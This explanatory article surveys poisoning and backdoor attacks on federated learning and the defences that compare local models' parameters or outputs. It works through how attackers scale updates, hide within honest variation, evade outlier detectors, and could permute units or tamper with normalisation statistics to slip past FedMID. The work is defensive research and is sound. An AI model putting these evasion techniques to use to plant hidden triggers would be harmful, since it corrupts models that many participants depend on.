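# Detecting poisoned updates in federated learning by comparing what local models compute

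## Federated learning and how it is poisoned

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that many people or organisations hold and do not want to hand over. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result of the training to a coordinating server, which averages the results into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, where photos and typed messages are good training data but private. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey whose title stands for "systematization of knowledge", lists several uses of federated learning, including next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, the personalisation of Apple's Siri and credit rating at the Chinese bank WeBank.

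The server never sees the clients' data and cannot check how they trained. A malicious client can poison the shared model by training on false data or making up the numbers it sends, because the server averages those numbers into the model. Most defences look for outliers among the numbers that clients send. A smaller group runs each client's model on some inputs and compares what the models compute.

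### One round of federated averaging

A neural network is, for storage purposes, a long list of numbers, its parameters. The algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, federated averaging or FedAvg, improves these parameters in rounds. At the start of a round the server picks a random subset of clients and sends them the current global model. Each chosen client makes several passes over its own data, nudging the parameters to reduce the error on one small batch of examples after another. It ends up with a local model. The local model's parameters minus the global model's parameters are the client's local update, and the server adds a weighted average of these updates to the global model:

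$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the global parameters in round $t$, $\Delta_k$ for the local update of client $k$, $n_k$ for that client's number of training examples, and $n$ for the total number of examples across the clients in the round. The fraction $n_k/n$ is the client's aggregation weight.

Averaging two trained networks can work well or badly, depending on their starting parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of networks to read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. When the two started from different random parameters, their average performed badly. When they started from the same parameters and trained on different data, the average did better on the full dataset than either network alone. FedAvg gives all clients the same starting point in every round, as in the second case.

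Suppose three clients have equal amounts of data, and one of the model's parameters is at 1.0. If the clients send updates of +0.2, +0.4 and +0.3 for that parameter, the average is +0.3 and the parameter moves to 1.3. Now suppose the third client is malicious and wants the parameter at −1.0, a change of −2.0. If it sends −2.0, the honest clients' updates dilute it and the average is only about −0.47. So the attacker multiplies its update by three and sends −6.0. The average is then (0.2 + 0.4 − 6.0)/3 = −1.8, and the parameter moves to −0.8, close to the attacker's target. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) call this model replacement in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. With it, a single attacker could, in one round, give the global model a hidden behaviour that worked on 100% of the attacker's inputs.

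A single client can move a plain average to any value, as *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) points out. A client can also lie about $n_k$. If the third client claims eight times as much data as each of the others, its aggregation weight rises to 0.8, and even an unscaled update of −2.0 moves the average to −1.54. For this reason, *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, gives every client the same weight.

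### What attackers want

An untargeted attack lowers the global model's overall accuracy and may make the model useless. Researchers often call it a Byzantine attack, after a problem about traitors in distributed computing. One simple method is label flipping. With digit classes 0 to 9, for example, the attacker relabels every 0 as a 9, every 1 as an 8 and so on, then trains as usual. An attacker can also use label flipping for a targeted attack, by relabeling only one class as another.

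A backdoor attack, which some papers call a targeted attack, leaves the model working normally until a trigger appears. The classic trigger is a patch of pixels, such as a 5 × 5 pattern. The attacker stamps the pattern on some of its training images, labels them all "bird" and mixes them with correctly labelled ones. The model learns the ordinary task, but it also learns that the pattern means "bird". The trigger can also be a natural feature of the image. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made image classifiers mistake cars with a racing stripe for birds, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the picture at the time of use.

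Accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR) describe the outcome of an attack. Accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that the global model classifies correctly. The ASR, as Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) define it in *SoK*, is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's label. For example, suppose the attacker's label is "bird" in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes. The test set has 9,000 images that are not birds, so if the model classifies 7,200 of them as birds once they carry the trigger pattern, the ASR is 80%. Only accuracy matters for an untargeted attack, but a backdoor requires both measures because an attack that ruins accuracy is easy to notice.

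ASR figures can overstate the effect of poisoning. Dao and colleagues tested triggers that the attacker optimises against the current global model, and on CIFAR-10 the ASR was as high as 60% before any malicious client had started poisoning. Such a trigger partly exploits weaknesses that a model has even without poisoning, and removing malicious clients cannot fix those. The ASR also depends on the number of attackers. In paired experiments, Lian and colleagues found that adding attackers who all trained on the same full trigger raised the ASR by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the configuration. Earlier papers had credited much of this gain to the design of the distributed backdoor, in which each attacker trains on one piece of the trigger.

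### What attackers control and what they know

In data poisoning, the malicious client follows the training procedure but uses bad data. In model poisoning, it interferes with the training itself or with the finished parameters. It may send random noise, reverse the sign of its update, or scale the update up as in the example above. Model poisoning is more powerful. On a next-word prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 malicious participants to reach 50% success on the backdoor with model replacement, and 400 with poisoned data alone. Many backdoor attacks combine data and model poisoning.

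Attackers also differ in what they know, and Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *FedMID*, distinguish three levels:

- The attacker knows nothing about the other clients. It has its own data and the global model that the server sends to everyone.
- The attacker knows statistics of the honest updates, such as their average or standard deviation, and can hide inside their normal spread. The "A Little Is Enough" attack works this way.
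- The attacker knows the defence and designs the update to get past it. This is an adaptive attack.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that the middle level is not very realistic, because an attacker who wants to see the honest updates first must wait for the slowest honest client and may then miss the deadline for submitting its own. Fang and colleagues studied an attacker with full knowledge of the honest clients' data and models, and they treat that case as an upper bound on the threat. It is still sensible to test against it.

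Nearly all defences assume a benign majority, meaning that honest clients outnumber malicious ones. Without one, the honest clients are the outliers. But the server samples clients afresh each round, and an honest majority in the population does not guarantee one in the sample. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 10 at random, malicious clients will make up most of the sample in about one round in 26. At the shares that Chen and colleagues consider practical, 1% to 10% of clients, this almost never happens. They also calculate that an attacker would have to compromise 71 of the 100 clients to be 99% sure of having at least four malicious clients in such a sample.

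### The standard defences

The usual first defence is to replace the average with a rule whose result a few extreme updates cannot shift far. Four such rules are common baselines in the literature. All four are parameter-based defences, which evaluate clients by the parameters or local updates they send.

The coordinate-wise median sets each parameter's update to the middle value across clients. For the updates +0.2, +0.4 and −6.0, that is +0.2. The trimmed mean drops a set number of the largest and smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Dropping one value at each end in the same example also gives +0.2. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) derives error rates for both rules.

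Multi-Krum compares whole updates. It sums the squared distances from each update to its nearest neighbours, then averages the updates with the smallest sums. It needs an estimate of the number of attackers, and at least five clients if there is one attacker.

FLTrust requires the server to hold a small clean dataset of its own, which it trains on to get a reference update. The server weights each client's update by how closely its direction matches the reference, giving zero weight to any update that points away from it, and rescales all updates to the reference's length. If the reference in the example is +0.3, the attacker's −6.0 gets zero weight, the two honest updates both become +0.3, and the combined update is also +0.3.

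Poisoned updates are hard to detect because honest clients also differ from one another. In the textbook case, every client's data is a random sample from one common source, so the data is independent and identically distributed (IID). Real clients hold non-IID data. One hospital sees different patients from another, and one person photographs dogs while another photographs food. Experimenters usually imitate this by drawing the share of each class in a client's data from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of shares that add up to one. A parameter, here called beta (many papers write alpha), controls the spread. A large beta gives every client roughly the same mix, while with a small beta one or two classes can make up most of a client's data. Dao and colleagues found values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in different papers, which makes the papers hard to compare. When beta is low,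 honest updates point in different directions, and González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) warn in *ByzFL* that a robust rule can wrongly discard honest clients as outliers.

The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues shows the effect by running 15 attacks against 17 defences, with IID data and with a Dirichlet split with parameter 0.5. The table gives their MNIST averages under FedOpt, a generalisation of FedAvg. The accuracy columns cover model-poisoning attacks, most of them untargeted, and the ASR columns cover data-poisoning attacks, most of them backdoors.

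| Rule | Accuracy, IID (%) | Accuracy, non-IID (%) | ASR, IID (%) | ASR, non-IID (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 75.1 | 56.5 | 90.9 | 75.7 |
| Median | 85.9 | 59.7 | 59.4 | 49.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 75.1 | 48.8 | 82.7 | 60.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 65.5 | 47.0 | 19.0 | 54.6 |
| FLTrust | 93.3 | 90.8 | 21.0 | 13.8 |

Only FLTrust holds up in all four columns, because it uses the clean dataset. Dao and colleagues object that a server with clean data contradicts the privacy guarantee federated learning is meant to give. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for non-IID data, but their own CIFAR-10 results are better than that suggests, at least for model poisoning. Under FedOpt with the uneven split, the median, Multi-Krum and FLTrust all average about 71% accuracy, against 57% for the plain average.

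Backdoors look worse. Dao and colleagues ran tests on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the clients malicious. A fixed pixel trigger reached an attack success rate of 58% under the plain average, 60% under the median and 83% under the trimmed mean. It reached only 12% under Multi-Krum, but the server was given the number of malicious updates in each round, which no real server has. The strongest optimised trigger reached 100% under all four aggregation rules.

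Of 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed in 2026, 11 listed no defence against poisoning, and most relied on FedAvg or a close variant. They also found that realistic conditions make many attacks weaker and less stable than published figures suggest, though several backdoors still worked well on image and text data. The field also lacks a standard evaluation method. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) complain in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* that papers differ in their datasets, data splits, attack settings and metrics.

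### Looking at what a model computes

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a vector, typically multiplies it by a matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. The layers between the input and the final prediction are called hidden layers, and the vector a hidden layer produces for a given input is called an intermediate output.

Many image networks also contain batch normalisation layers, which keep these vectors on a steady scale. Such a layer takes each component $z$ of the vector, subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a scale $a$ and a shift $b$ that the network has learned:

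$$z' = a\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + b$$

During training, the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the current batch. Afterwards it uses running averages saved during training. The difference matters when the network receives unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the stored mean is 4 and the stored standard deviation is 1, and two inputs of random noise produce the values 13 and 15. Normalizing with the stored figures gives 9 and 11 (before scale and shift), far outside the range that later layers received in training. Normalizing with the batch's own mean of 14 and standard deviation of 1 gives −1 and +1.

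A server that receives each client's update separately can add it to the global model to get that client's local model. It can then run every local model on the same test inputs and compare the intermediate outputs or the predictions. Han and colleagues describe FedMID as a defence that uses "functional mappings of local models". A functional mapping is the relation between inputs and outputs that a model computes, whatever its parameters. FLARE, a defence from 2022, also compares the outputs of hidden layers. The reasoning behind these defences is that a poisoned model must compute something different from an honest one on at least some inputs, or it would do no harm. The server still has to choose inputs that reveal the difference.

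## Why distance between parameters can mislead

Running every local model on test inputs takes a server more computation than comparing the parameters it has received. Han and colleagues justify the extra computation with two objections to parameter-based defences. The first, which they call functional inconsistency, is that a local update doesn't fully show how the model's mapping from inputs to outputs has changed. The update records how far each parameter moved, but not how the parameters work together. The second, structural inconsistency, is that a network's layers differ in size and scale, which a defence ignores when it joins all their parameters into one vector.

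### The same function from different parameters

Consider a network with one input $x$, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies $x$ by an input weight and applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The output is the sum of the hidden values, each multiplied by its output weight. Suppose the input weights are (1, −2) and the output weights are (3, 5). For $x = 2$ the hidden values are 2 and 0, and the output is 6. For $x = -1$ they are 0 and 2, and the output is 10.

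Now list the same two hidden units in the opposite order. The input weights become (−2, 1) and the output weights (5, 3), and the output is the same as before for every $x$. Yet the distance between the two parameter vectors is

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2 + 2^2 + 2^2} = \sqrt{26} \approx 5.1$$

which is large, given that each vector is only about 6.2 long.

This property is called permutation invariance, and it holds for any number of hidden units. If $W_1$ holds the input weights, $W_2$ the output weights and $\sigma$ is the non-linear function, then for every matrix $P$ that reorders the hidden units

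$$\sigma(xW_1P)\,P^{T}W_2 = \sigma(xW_1)\,W_2$$

The function $\sigma$ acts on each hidden unit separately, so $P^T$ undoes the reordering. A layer with 100 hidden units has about $10^{158}$ equivalent orderings. Han and colleagues argue that a parameter-based defence could therefore mistake an honest client for a malicious one.

### Small changes that do harm

The opposite error is to accept a harmful update because it lies close to the honest ones. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that exploits this error. For each parameter $j$, the attacker estimates the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest values, and all the clients it controls send $\mu_j + z\sigma_j$, with $z$ small enough to keep the update close to the honest ones. When the data is IID, the attacker can estimate both $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ by training honestly on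 its own clients' data, without seeing anyone else's updates.

The number $z$ controls how far the attacker shifts its value. With 24 malicious clients out of 50, the attacker wants two honest clients to report higher values than its own, so that its value becomes the median. The formula of Baruch and colleagues gives a limit of $z = 1.75$ in this case.

Krum, the original form of Multi-Krum, also fails against these updates. It keeps only the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to its nearest neighbours. In a simplified case with 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, Krum uses 37 neighbours. Suppose that the honest values vary independently, and let $S^2$ be the sum of the variances $\sigma_j^2$ over all parameters. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about $2S^2$. A malicious update with $z = 1$ is equally far from each honest update, but it is identical to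 the 11 other malicious ones. The sum is therefore about $37 \times 2S^2 = 74S^2$ for an honest client and $26 \times 2S^2 = 52S^2$ for a malicious one, so Krum picks a malicious update.

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on a small CIFAR-10 network that reached 59.6% accuracy without it. With a fifth of the clients malicious and $z = 1$, the network lost 66% of its original accuracy under Krum, 45% under the trimmed mean, and 52% under Bulyan, which combines the two. The loss was smallest under the plain average, at 28%, because averaging dilutes a small shift instead of selecting it. To plant a backdoor triggered by a pixel pattern, they trained the malicious model to stay near the honest mean and then forced every parameter to within 0.2 standard deviations of it. The backdoor succeeded on 81% to 95% of CIFAR-10 images under the three robust rules, and on 7% under the plain average.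 With a larger $z$ on MNIST, however, it succeeded every time under the plain average.

These experiments used IID data. The untargeted version did much less damage when Han and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with uneven data and a fifth of the clients malicious. The plain average had 71.6% accuracy, down from 75.1% without attackers, and FedMID did no better at 71.4%. FedMID did better against the backdoor version, with an ASR of 11.9%, compared with 52.0% for the plain average.

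### One vector for all the layers

The squared distance between two updates is a sum with one term per parameter. A layer can dominate that sum because it has many parameters or because its parameters vary a lot from client to client.

*Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) uses a small image network whose layers differ greatly in size. The first convolutional layer, which slides small filters over the image, has about 600 parameters. The first dense layer, where every unit connects to every value from the layer before, has 1.6 million. If a malicious update differs from an honest one by 0.001 in each dense parameter and by 0.02 in each convolutional one, the dense layer adds 1.6 to the squared distance and the convolutional layer adds only 0.24, even though each of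 its parameters differs by 20 times as much.

Large values can distort the distance too. Fang and colleagues point out that a single parameter can substantially change the Euclidean distance between two local models.

FedMID corrects for this by rescaling its distances layer by layer before averaging them. The correction doesn't depend on comparing outputs, so a server could rescale parameter distances in the same way. Structural inconsistency is therefore an argument only against treating all the parameters as one long vector.

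### FedMID's three measurements

Han and colleagues support their objections with measurements on ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million parameters. They first trained five clients on the same CIFAR-10 data from the same starting weights, varying only the order of the examples. They measured the distance between the clients' updates in each layer, relative to its value after the first pass over the data, and found that it kept growing.

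The FedMID paper also measures how far apart CIFAR-10 test images lie in each model's hidden layers, and compares these distances between models. The differences between models barely changed during training, and sometimes shrank. However, the defence itself uses random noise as its test input rather than real images, and this measurement doesn't show that noise would give equally stable results.

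In the next experiment, two of the ten clients flipped labels. Han and colleagues divided the distance among honest clients by the distance between honest and malicious ones. A ratio near one means that honest clients are about as far from each other as from the attackers. The ratio rose during training when they compared parameters, and was far lower when they compared intermediate outputs. This is good evidence for comparing outputs, because the server has to separate honest clients from malicious ones. But the experiment tested only label flipping, which changes a model's answers on ordinary images far more than a backdoor does.

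In the experiment on structural inconsistency, 20 clients trained on non-IID data with FedAvg for 100 rounds, and the variance of their updates was compared by layer. Updates to the early blocks varied much more than updates to the final ones. This confirms the difference in scale, but it doesn't show which layers contribute most to the distance, because that also depends on how many parameters each layer has. In a standard ResNet-18, the last group of blocks has about 8.4 million parameters and the first about 0.15 million. The variance per parameter would have to be more than 50 times higher in the first group for the two to contribute equally.

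### How common are permutations?

Permutations like the one in the example may be rare in federated learning, although the mathematics is correct. All clients in a round start from the same global model, so a hidden unit that responds to vertical edges starts in the same position in every client's model. In FedMID's default setup, each client then makes only one pass over its data, and two units would have to swap roles during that pass to produce a permutation. Clients that train for longer can drift further apart, but a full swap still seems unlikely.

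Growing distance between updates doesn't prove that units have swapped. Training on batches in random order moves the parameters, and many of those movements have little or no effect on the output. In the small network above, multiplying a unit's input weight by ten and dividing its output weight by ten leaves the function unchanged. Similarly, doubling all the weights that feed into batch normalisation also doubles the mean it subtracts and the standard deviation it divides by, so the doubling cancels out. Such changes can build up gradually, which makes them a more plausible source of distance than permutations. A direct test for permutations would be to reorder one client's units to match another's as closely as possible and see whether the distance drops, but Han and colleagues don't report one.

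Even if an honest client did send back a permuted model, a defence would be right to exclude it, because the server averages the local models' parameters. Averaging the two equivalent networks above gives input weights (−0.5, −0.5) and output weights (4, 4). For $x = 2$, the averaged network outputs 0, while both originals output 6. McMahan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they averaged networks with different random starts.

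An attacker could exploit this by training honestly, shuffling the hidden units consistently and sending the result. FedMID compares distances between pairs of inputs inside each model, which don't depend on the order of the units, so the shuffled model would score exactly as well as the honest one. None of the attacks in the FedMID paper does this.

A weaker version of the functional inconsistency claim still holds and is useful. Updates that move a model's parameters the same distance can have very different effects on what the model computes, and "A Little Is Enough" shows that an attacker can choose a direction in which small changes do a lot of harm.

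### Comparing which parameters matter

A better measure on parameters can recover some of this information. Before FedMID, several of its authors had published a parameter-based defence called FedCPA, short for federated learning with critical parameter analysis. Han, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis*, score the importance of parameter $n$ in client $i$'s model as

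$$p_i[n] = |\Delta_i[n] \cdot \theta_i[n]|$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters of the local model and $\Delta_i$ for the local update. A parameter scores high if it is large and also changed a lot in training. The server ranks all parameters by this score and keeps two lists per client, the top 1% and the bottom 1%.

The server then compares the lists of each pair of clients. It measures their overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of parameters on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two clients list four parameters each and share three, their Jaccard similarity is 3/5. For the shared parameters, the server also computes the Spearman correlation, which is high when both clients rank them in the same order. It adds these figures for the top and bottom lists to get the similarity of the two models. Clients whose models resemble neither the other clients'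 models nor the previous global model get less weight.

FedCPA is based on an experiment with honest clients on CIFAR-10. After a round of training, the most and least important parameters largely kept their ranks, and most changes in rank were among those in between. In poisoned models, the ranks of the most and least important parameters changed more. The stability in honest models is also evidence that units don't often swap places, because FedCPA identifies parameters by their position and frequent swaps would keep honest clients' lists from matching.

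The bottom list mattered most. With a backdoor on CIFAR-10, leaving it out raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 12.5% to 36.8%, while leaving out the top list raised it only to 18.9%. Han, Park and colleagues suggest that poisoning uses parameters that honest training leaves idle. But the method is sensitive to list length. With lists of 0.5% and 5% instead of 1%, the ASR was 63.4% and 51.6%, no better than the 50.9% with plain averaging.

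How close FedCPA comes to FedMID depends on which paper's figure for FedCPA is used. In the FedMID paper, the same kind of backdoor on CIFAR-10 has an attack success rate of 50.9% under the plain average, 18.5% under FedCPA and 11.8% under FedMID. FedCPA, which still compares parameters, therefore achieves more than four fifths of FedMID's improvement. FedCPA's own paper reports 12.5%, which is almost the same as FedMID's 11.8%.

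### Newer parameter-based defences

Work from 2025 and 2026 addresses the same objections in other ways. García-Márquez and colleagues address structural inconsistency by applying a rule such as Krum to each layer separately. They also replace Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which compares only the directions of updates, and shorten updates longer than the median. They prove that applying a rule layer by layer preserves its formal robustness guarantee. For Krum, the guarantee can improve, because Krum's error bound grows with the square root of the number of parameters compared at once.

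Their results suggest that separating the layers solves only part of the problem. On face photos split by person, with no attackers, Krum averaged 72.4% accuracy over the last rounds. Applying it layer by layer gave 71.2%, using cosine distance with clipping gave 87.0%, and combining the two gave 88.5%. On CIFAR-10, however, separating the layers raised accuracy from 84.4% to 86.5%, while cosine distance alone slightly lowered it.

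FedRoLA also works layer by layer. According to *FedGraM* (2025), the server picks the layers that react most to malicious behaviour, compares each client's update in those layers with the global update and with other clients' updates, and combines the results in a weighted vote. For language models, *FedLNS* (2026) screens clients using only signatures of their normalisation layers, because processing complete updates takes more resources as models grow. Working by layer does not guarantee protection. In *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), an adaptive attacker still skews a rule that takes medians of group averages in each layer.

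*MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to addressing functional inconsistency without running the models. It begins with 3DFed, a backdoor attack that keeps the norm of its updates small, adds noise so that they don't resemble each other, and sends decoys for outlier detectors to flag. In a test with 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, the cosine similarity between malicious and honest updates was around −0.08. One pair of honest clients was even less similar, at −0.54, so cosine similarity could not separate the two groups.

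The server has neither the trigger nor clean data, so it cannot directly measure how much the trigger changes each neuron's output. Wan and colleagues instead use an upper bound, the neuron's Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. The server can compute this from the weights alone. It keeps the highest 5% of values in each layer and clusters the clients by Wasserstein distance, which compares the distribution of the values and ignores their order. For example, the lists (1, 2, 9) and (9, 1, 2) are about 10.7 apart in Euclidean distance, but their Wasserstein distance is zero. Permuting the hidden units therefore does not change the Wasserstein distance. However, a high bound shows only that a neuron could react strongly to some input, not that it reacts to a trigger.

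*PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) is one of two other 2025 defences against attackers who hide within the normal variation among honest updates. It treats too much similarity as suspicious. Each client's score is its closeness to the others multiplied by the relative spread among its closest neighbours. If $f$ malicious clients send identical updates, as in "A Little Is Enough", that spread is zero and so is their weight. The server has to know $f$, and an attacker can add noise to make its copies differ, as 3DFed already does.

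*Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the median and the trimmed mean but reduces the spread of the updates. The server finds the update farthest from the extreme values and adds copies of it to the pool before taking the median or trimmed mean. With 100 clients, it adds 50 copies. On MNIST, with a fifth of the clients malicious and an attack designed against these rules, the error rate was 23% with the ordinary median and 5% with the version that adds copies. The chosen update may itself be malicious, since two of the attacks pushed the error rate to 91% when the server used that update alone. If the server copied a malicious update, 80 of the 150 updates in the pool would still come from honest clients, so the median would still have an honest majority.

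Neither of these methods uses what the models compute. *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence* (2026) returns to that idea by measuring how differently a client's model and the global model organise their inputs, based on which units become active.

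## Test inputs and access to individual models

A server that runs local models to find the poisoned ones can only detect differences that appear on its test inputs. Random noise is the easiest input to obtain because nobody has to supply it. Real images test more of what the models have learned, but someone has to provide them. Most of these defences also require separate access to each client's local model, which many federated systems deliberately hide from the server.

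### Random noise

In FedMID, the server gives every local model the same image-sized arrays of numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). *FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) does much the same, with 100 new noise inputs in every round. Noise reveals nothing about anyone's data, but the models have never trained on anything like it, so their responses can be odd, and batch normalisation can make them odder.

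The first layer of an image network might have one filter that averages a 3 × 3 patch of pixels and another that finds edges by subtracting a pixel from its neighbour. Neighbouring pixels in a photo are nearly equal, so if pixel values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the averaging filter's output has a standard deviation close to 1 and the edge filter's is much smaller, say 0.2. In noise with the same mean and standard deviation, neighbouring pixels are independent, so the averaging filter's output has a standard deviation of 1/3 and the edge filter's is √2, or about 1.41.

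Batch normalisation then divides each filter's output by the standard deviation stored during training. On photos, both normalised outputs have a standard deviation of 1. On noise, the averaging filter's output has a standard deviation of 0.33/1 = 0.33 and the edge filter's 1.41/0.2 = 7.1. The edge filter's output is therefore 21 times as strong as the averaging filter's, a ratio that never occurred in training. The next layer receives these outputs, and the distortion can grow from layer to layer.

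Han and colleagues correct for this by switching the batch normalisation layers to training mode, which makes them use the current batch's statistics. In the example, the layer divides the averaging filter's output by 0.33 and the edge filter's by 1.41, so both have a standard deviation of 1 again. The client's learned scale and shift don't change, so differences between clients in these parameters still show up.

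Han and colleagues argue that the normalised outputs for noise then follow the same distribution as those for real data, roughly a standard normal. This claim is too strong, because normalisation fixes only the mean and standard deviation. Suppose a filter outputs 0, 0, 0 and 4 on four real images, and 1, 1, 3 and 3 on four noise images. After normalisation, the real images give −0.58 three times and 1.73 once, and the noise images give −1 twice and +1 twice. Both sets have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but after ReLU the filter is active on one of the four real images and two of the four noise images. Batch normalisation also treats each filter separately, so it can't restore the correlations between filters that real images produce, such as between filters for fur and ears, which tend to appear in the same picture.

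The correction could also let an attacker tamper with a layer's stored statistics without FedMID detecting it. In training mode the layer ignores these statistics, so changing them doesn't affect the outputs that FedMID compares. But the finished global model will use them, so the tampering could affect that model if the server averages the statistics along with the parameters.

How well noise works probably depends on the architecture too. The server has no stored statistics to replace in a network without normalisation layers, or in one with layer normalisation, which is standard in language models and always computes its statistics from the current input. For handwritten characters and clothing images, Hallaji and colleagues use a plain network with three hidden layers of 256, 256 and 128 units. For CIFAR-10 they use a ResNet-18, which normally has batch normalisation, but they don't mention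 which statistics it uses on noise. They expect the choice of noise distribution to matter little, because FedNIA relies on relative differences between models, but they tested only Gaussian noise.

The number of noise inputs seems to matter little, at least above 100. Han and colleagues tried 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 inputs against a backdoor on CIFAR-10. The ASR stayed between 11.6% and 12.2%, with no trend and a standard deviation of almost 2 points in each case. They conclude that fewer than 100 would also do, but they didn't test this. One likely reason 100 is enough is that a convolutional filter produces a value for every position in an image. If its output is a 32 × 32 map, 100 images yield 102,400 values for estimating the mean and standard deviation. FedMID also compares distances between pairs of inputs, and 100 inputs form 4,950 pairs.

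### Finding a backdoor without its trigger

The server doesn't have the trigger, and random noise will almost never contain it. Whether noise still exposes the backdoor depends on how the poisoned model detects the trigger.

Suppose one hidden unit adds up the 25 pixels of a 5 × 5 trigger and passes the sum through ReLU. If every trigger pixel is 2, the trigger's sum is 50. The sum of 25 noise pixels has mean 0 and standard deviation 5, so it is positive, and the unit is active, for half of the noise inputs. A server could detect that the same unit behaves differently in honest models.

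If the unit subtracts 40 from the sum before ReLU, the trigger still produces an output of 10, so the backdoor still works. Noise produces an output only if the sum is more than eight standard deviations above its mean, which practically never happens. The unit's output on noise is therefore almost always zero, like that of an idle unit in an honest model.

Hallaji and colleagues offer a more general analysis. Let $\phi(w)$ be a model's average activations over the noise inputs, where $w$ stands for its parameters. For a small local update $\Delta$,

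$$\|\phi(w+\Delta)-\phi(w)\|^2 \approx \Delta^T J^T J\,\Delta$$

where the matrix $J$ holds the derivatives of the average activations with respect to the parameters. A noise test therefore weights each change in the parameters by its effect on the activations. The formula also shows what the test misses. If $J\Delta$ is close to zero, the update hardly changes the average activations on noise, whatever it does to images with a trigger. Averaging can hide rare reactions as well. A unit that outputs 10 on one noise input in 100 and nothing on the others raises its average by only 0.1.

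In practice, attackers usually create a backdoor by training on triggered and clean images together rather than building it unit by unit, and this training changes many parameters at once. The low ASR in FedMID's backdoor test suggests that noise inputs can reveal some of these side effects. Han and colleagues used small pixel markers as triggers in this test, and Hallaji and colleagues used pixel and noise patterns. A natural feature used as a trigger, such as a racing stripe on a car, would be harder to detect because noise resembles it even less.

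Random noise may still be usable as test input, although *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) objects that models don't make meaningful predictions on it. The server needs honest models' outputs to be more similar to each other than to malicious models' outputs, and meaningless outputs can meet that condition. Honest models are likely to produce similar outputs on noise because all local models in a round start from the same global model. But the server can't use noise to check whether a model still recognises real objects, such as cats.

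### A few real images on the server

*FLARE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) gives the server ten clean images from a single class. Trusted clients supply them, so they have to share ten records with the server. That may be acceptable for photos of clothes, but less so for medical images such as the tissue samples in one of FLARE's test datasets. The server runs the ten images through each local model and compares the outputs of the last hidden layer. Before the first round, it also trains the initial global model on these images. This helps clients' models classify the images correctly later, which makes models from honest clients more likely to produce similar outputs.

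Clean images can expose a backdoor even though they don't contain the trigger. In a test on tissue images, Wang and colleagues compared the hidden outputs of local models from nine honest clients and one backdoor attacker. For each of the three images they tried, the honest models' outputs lay close together and the attacker's lay further away. Their plots for the Fashion-MNIST clothing dataset show a similar separation in each of three randomly chosen classes, so the test image's class may not matter much for this kind of attack. It could matter more for an attack that only relabels cats as dogs, which might barely change the outputs for pictures of ships.

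Wang and colleagues report that FLARE is effective with seven or more images, but they don't give the ASR for different numbers of images. It doesn't follow that seven real images are as useful as 100 noise inputs, because FLARE and FedMID use different networks, attacks and ways of comparing outputs.

*FedGraM* requires one image from every class, so ten for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100. The server uses them to check how well each model's hidden representation separates the classes, which it could not do with images from a single class. A participating organisation could act as the server and collect the images, or clients could contribute them to a shared public set. In a demonstration from early in training, class separation on ten images was a better indicator of which local models generalised well than accuracy on 100 images. Accuracy is a coarse measure on such small sets, since it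 can take only 11 values on ten images.

The server in the FedGraM experiments draws its images from the clients' own data, so these images match the training data better than images collected elsewhere might. FedGraM measures class separation to detect untargeted attacks, the only kind it is meant to stop. A backdoored model that works normally on clean images may separate the classes as well as an honest model does.

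A fixed test set can also go out of date. Hallaji and colleagues point out that using one assumes the data distribution doesn't change. A server could replace the images from time to time, but then trusted clients would have to keep supplying new ones.

### Synthetic images and guessed triggers

The server can also generate its test images. Wang and colleagues describe PDGAN, a 2019 defence that uses a generative network to reconstruct training data from the clients' updates. The server measures each local model's accuracy on the generated data and removes clients whose accuracy is below a threshold. The generated images test ordinary classification, as real images would, without requiring clients to share any real ones. But the server learns more about the clients' private data as the reconstruction improves.

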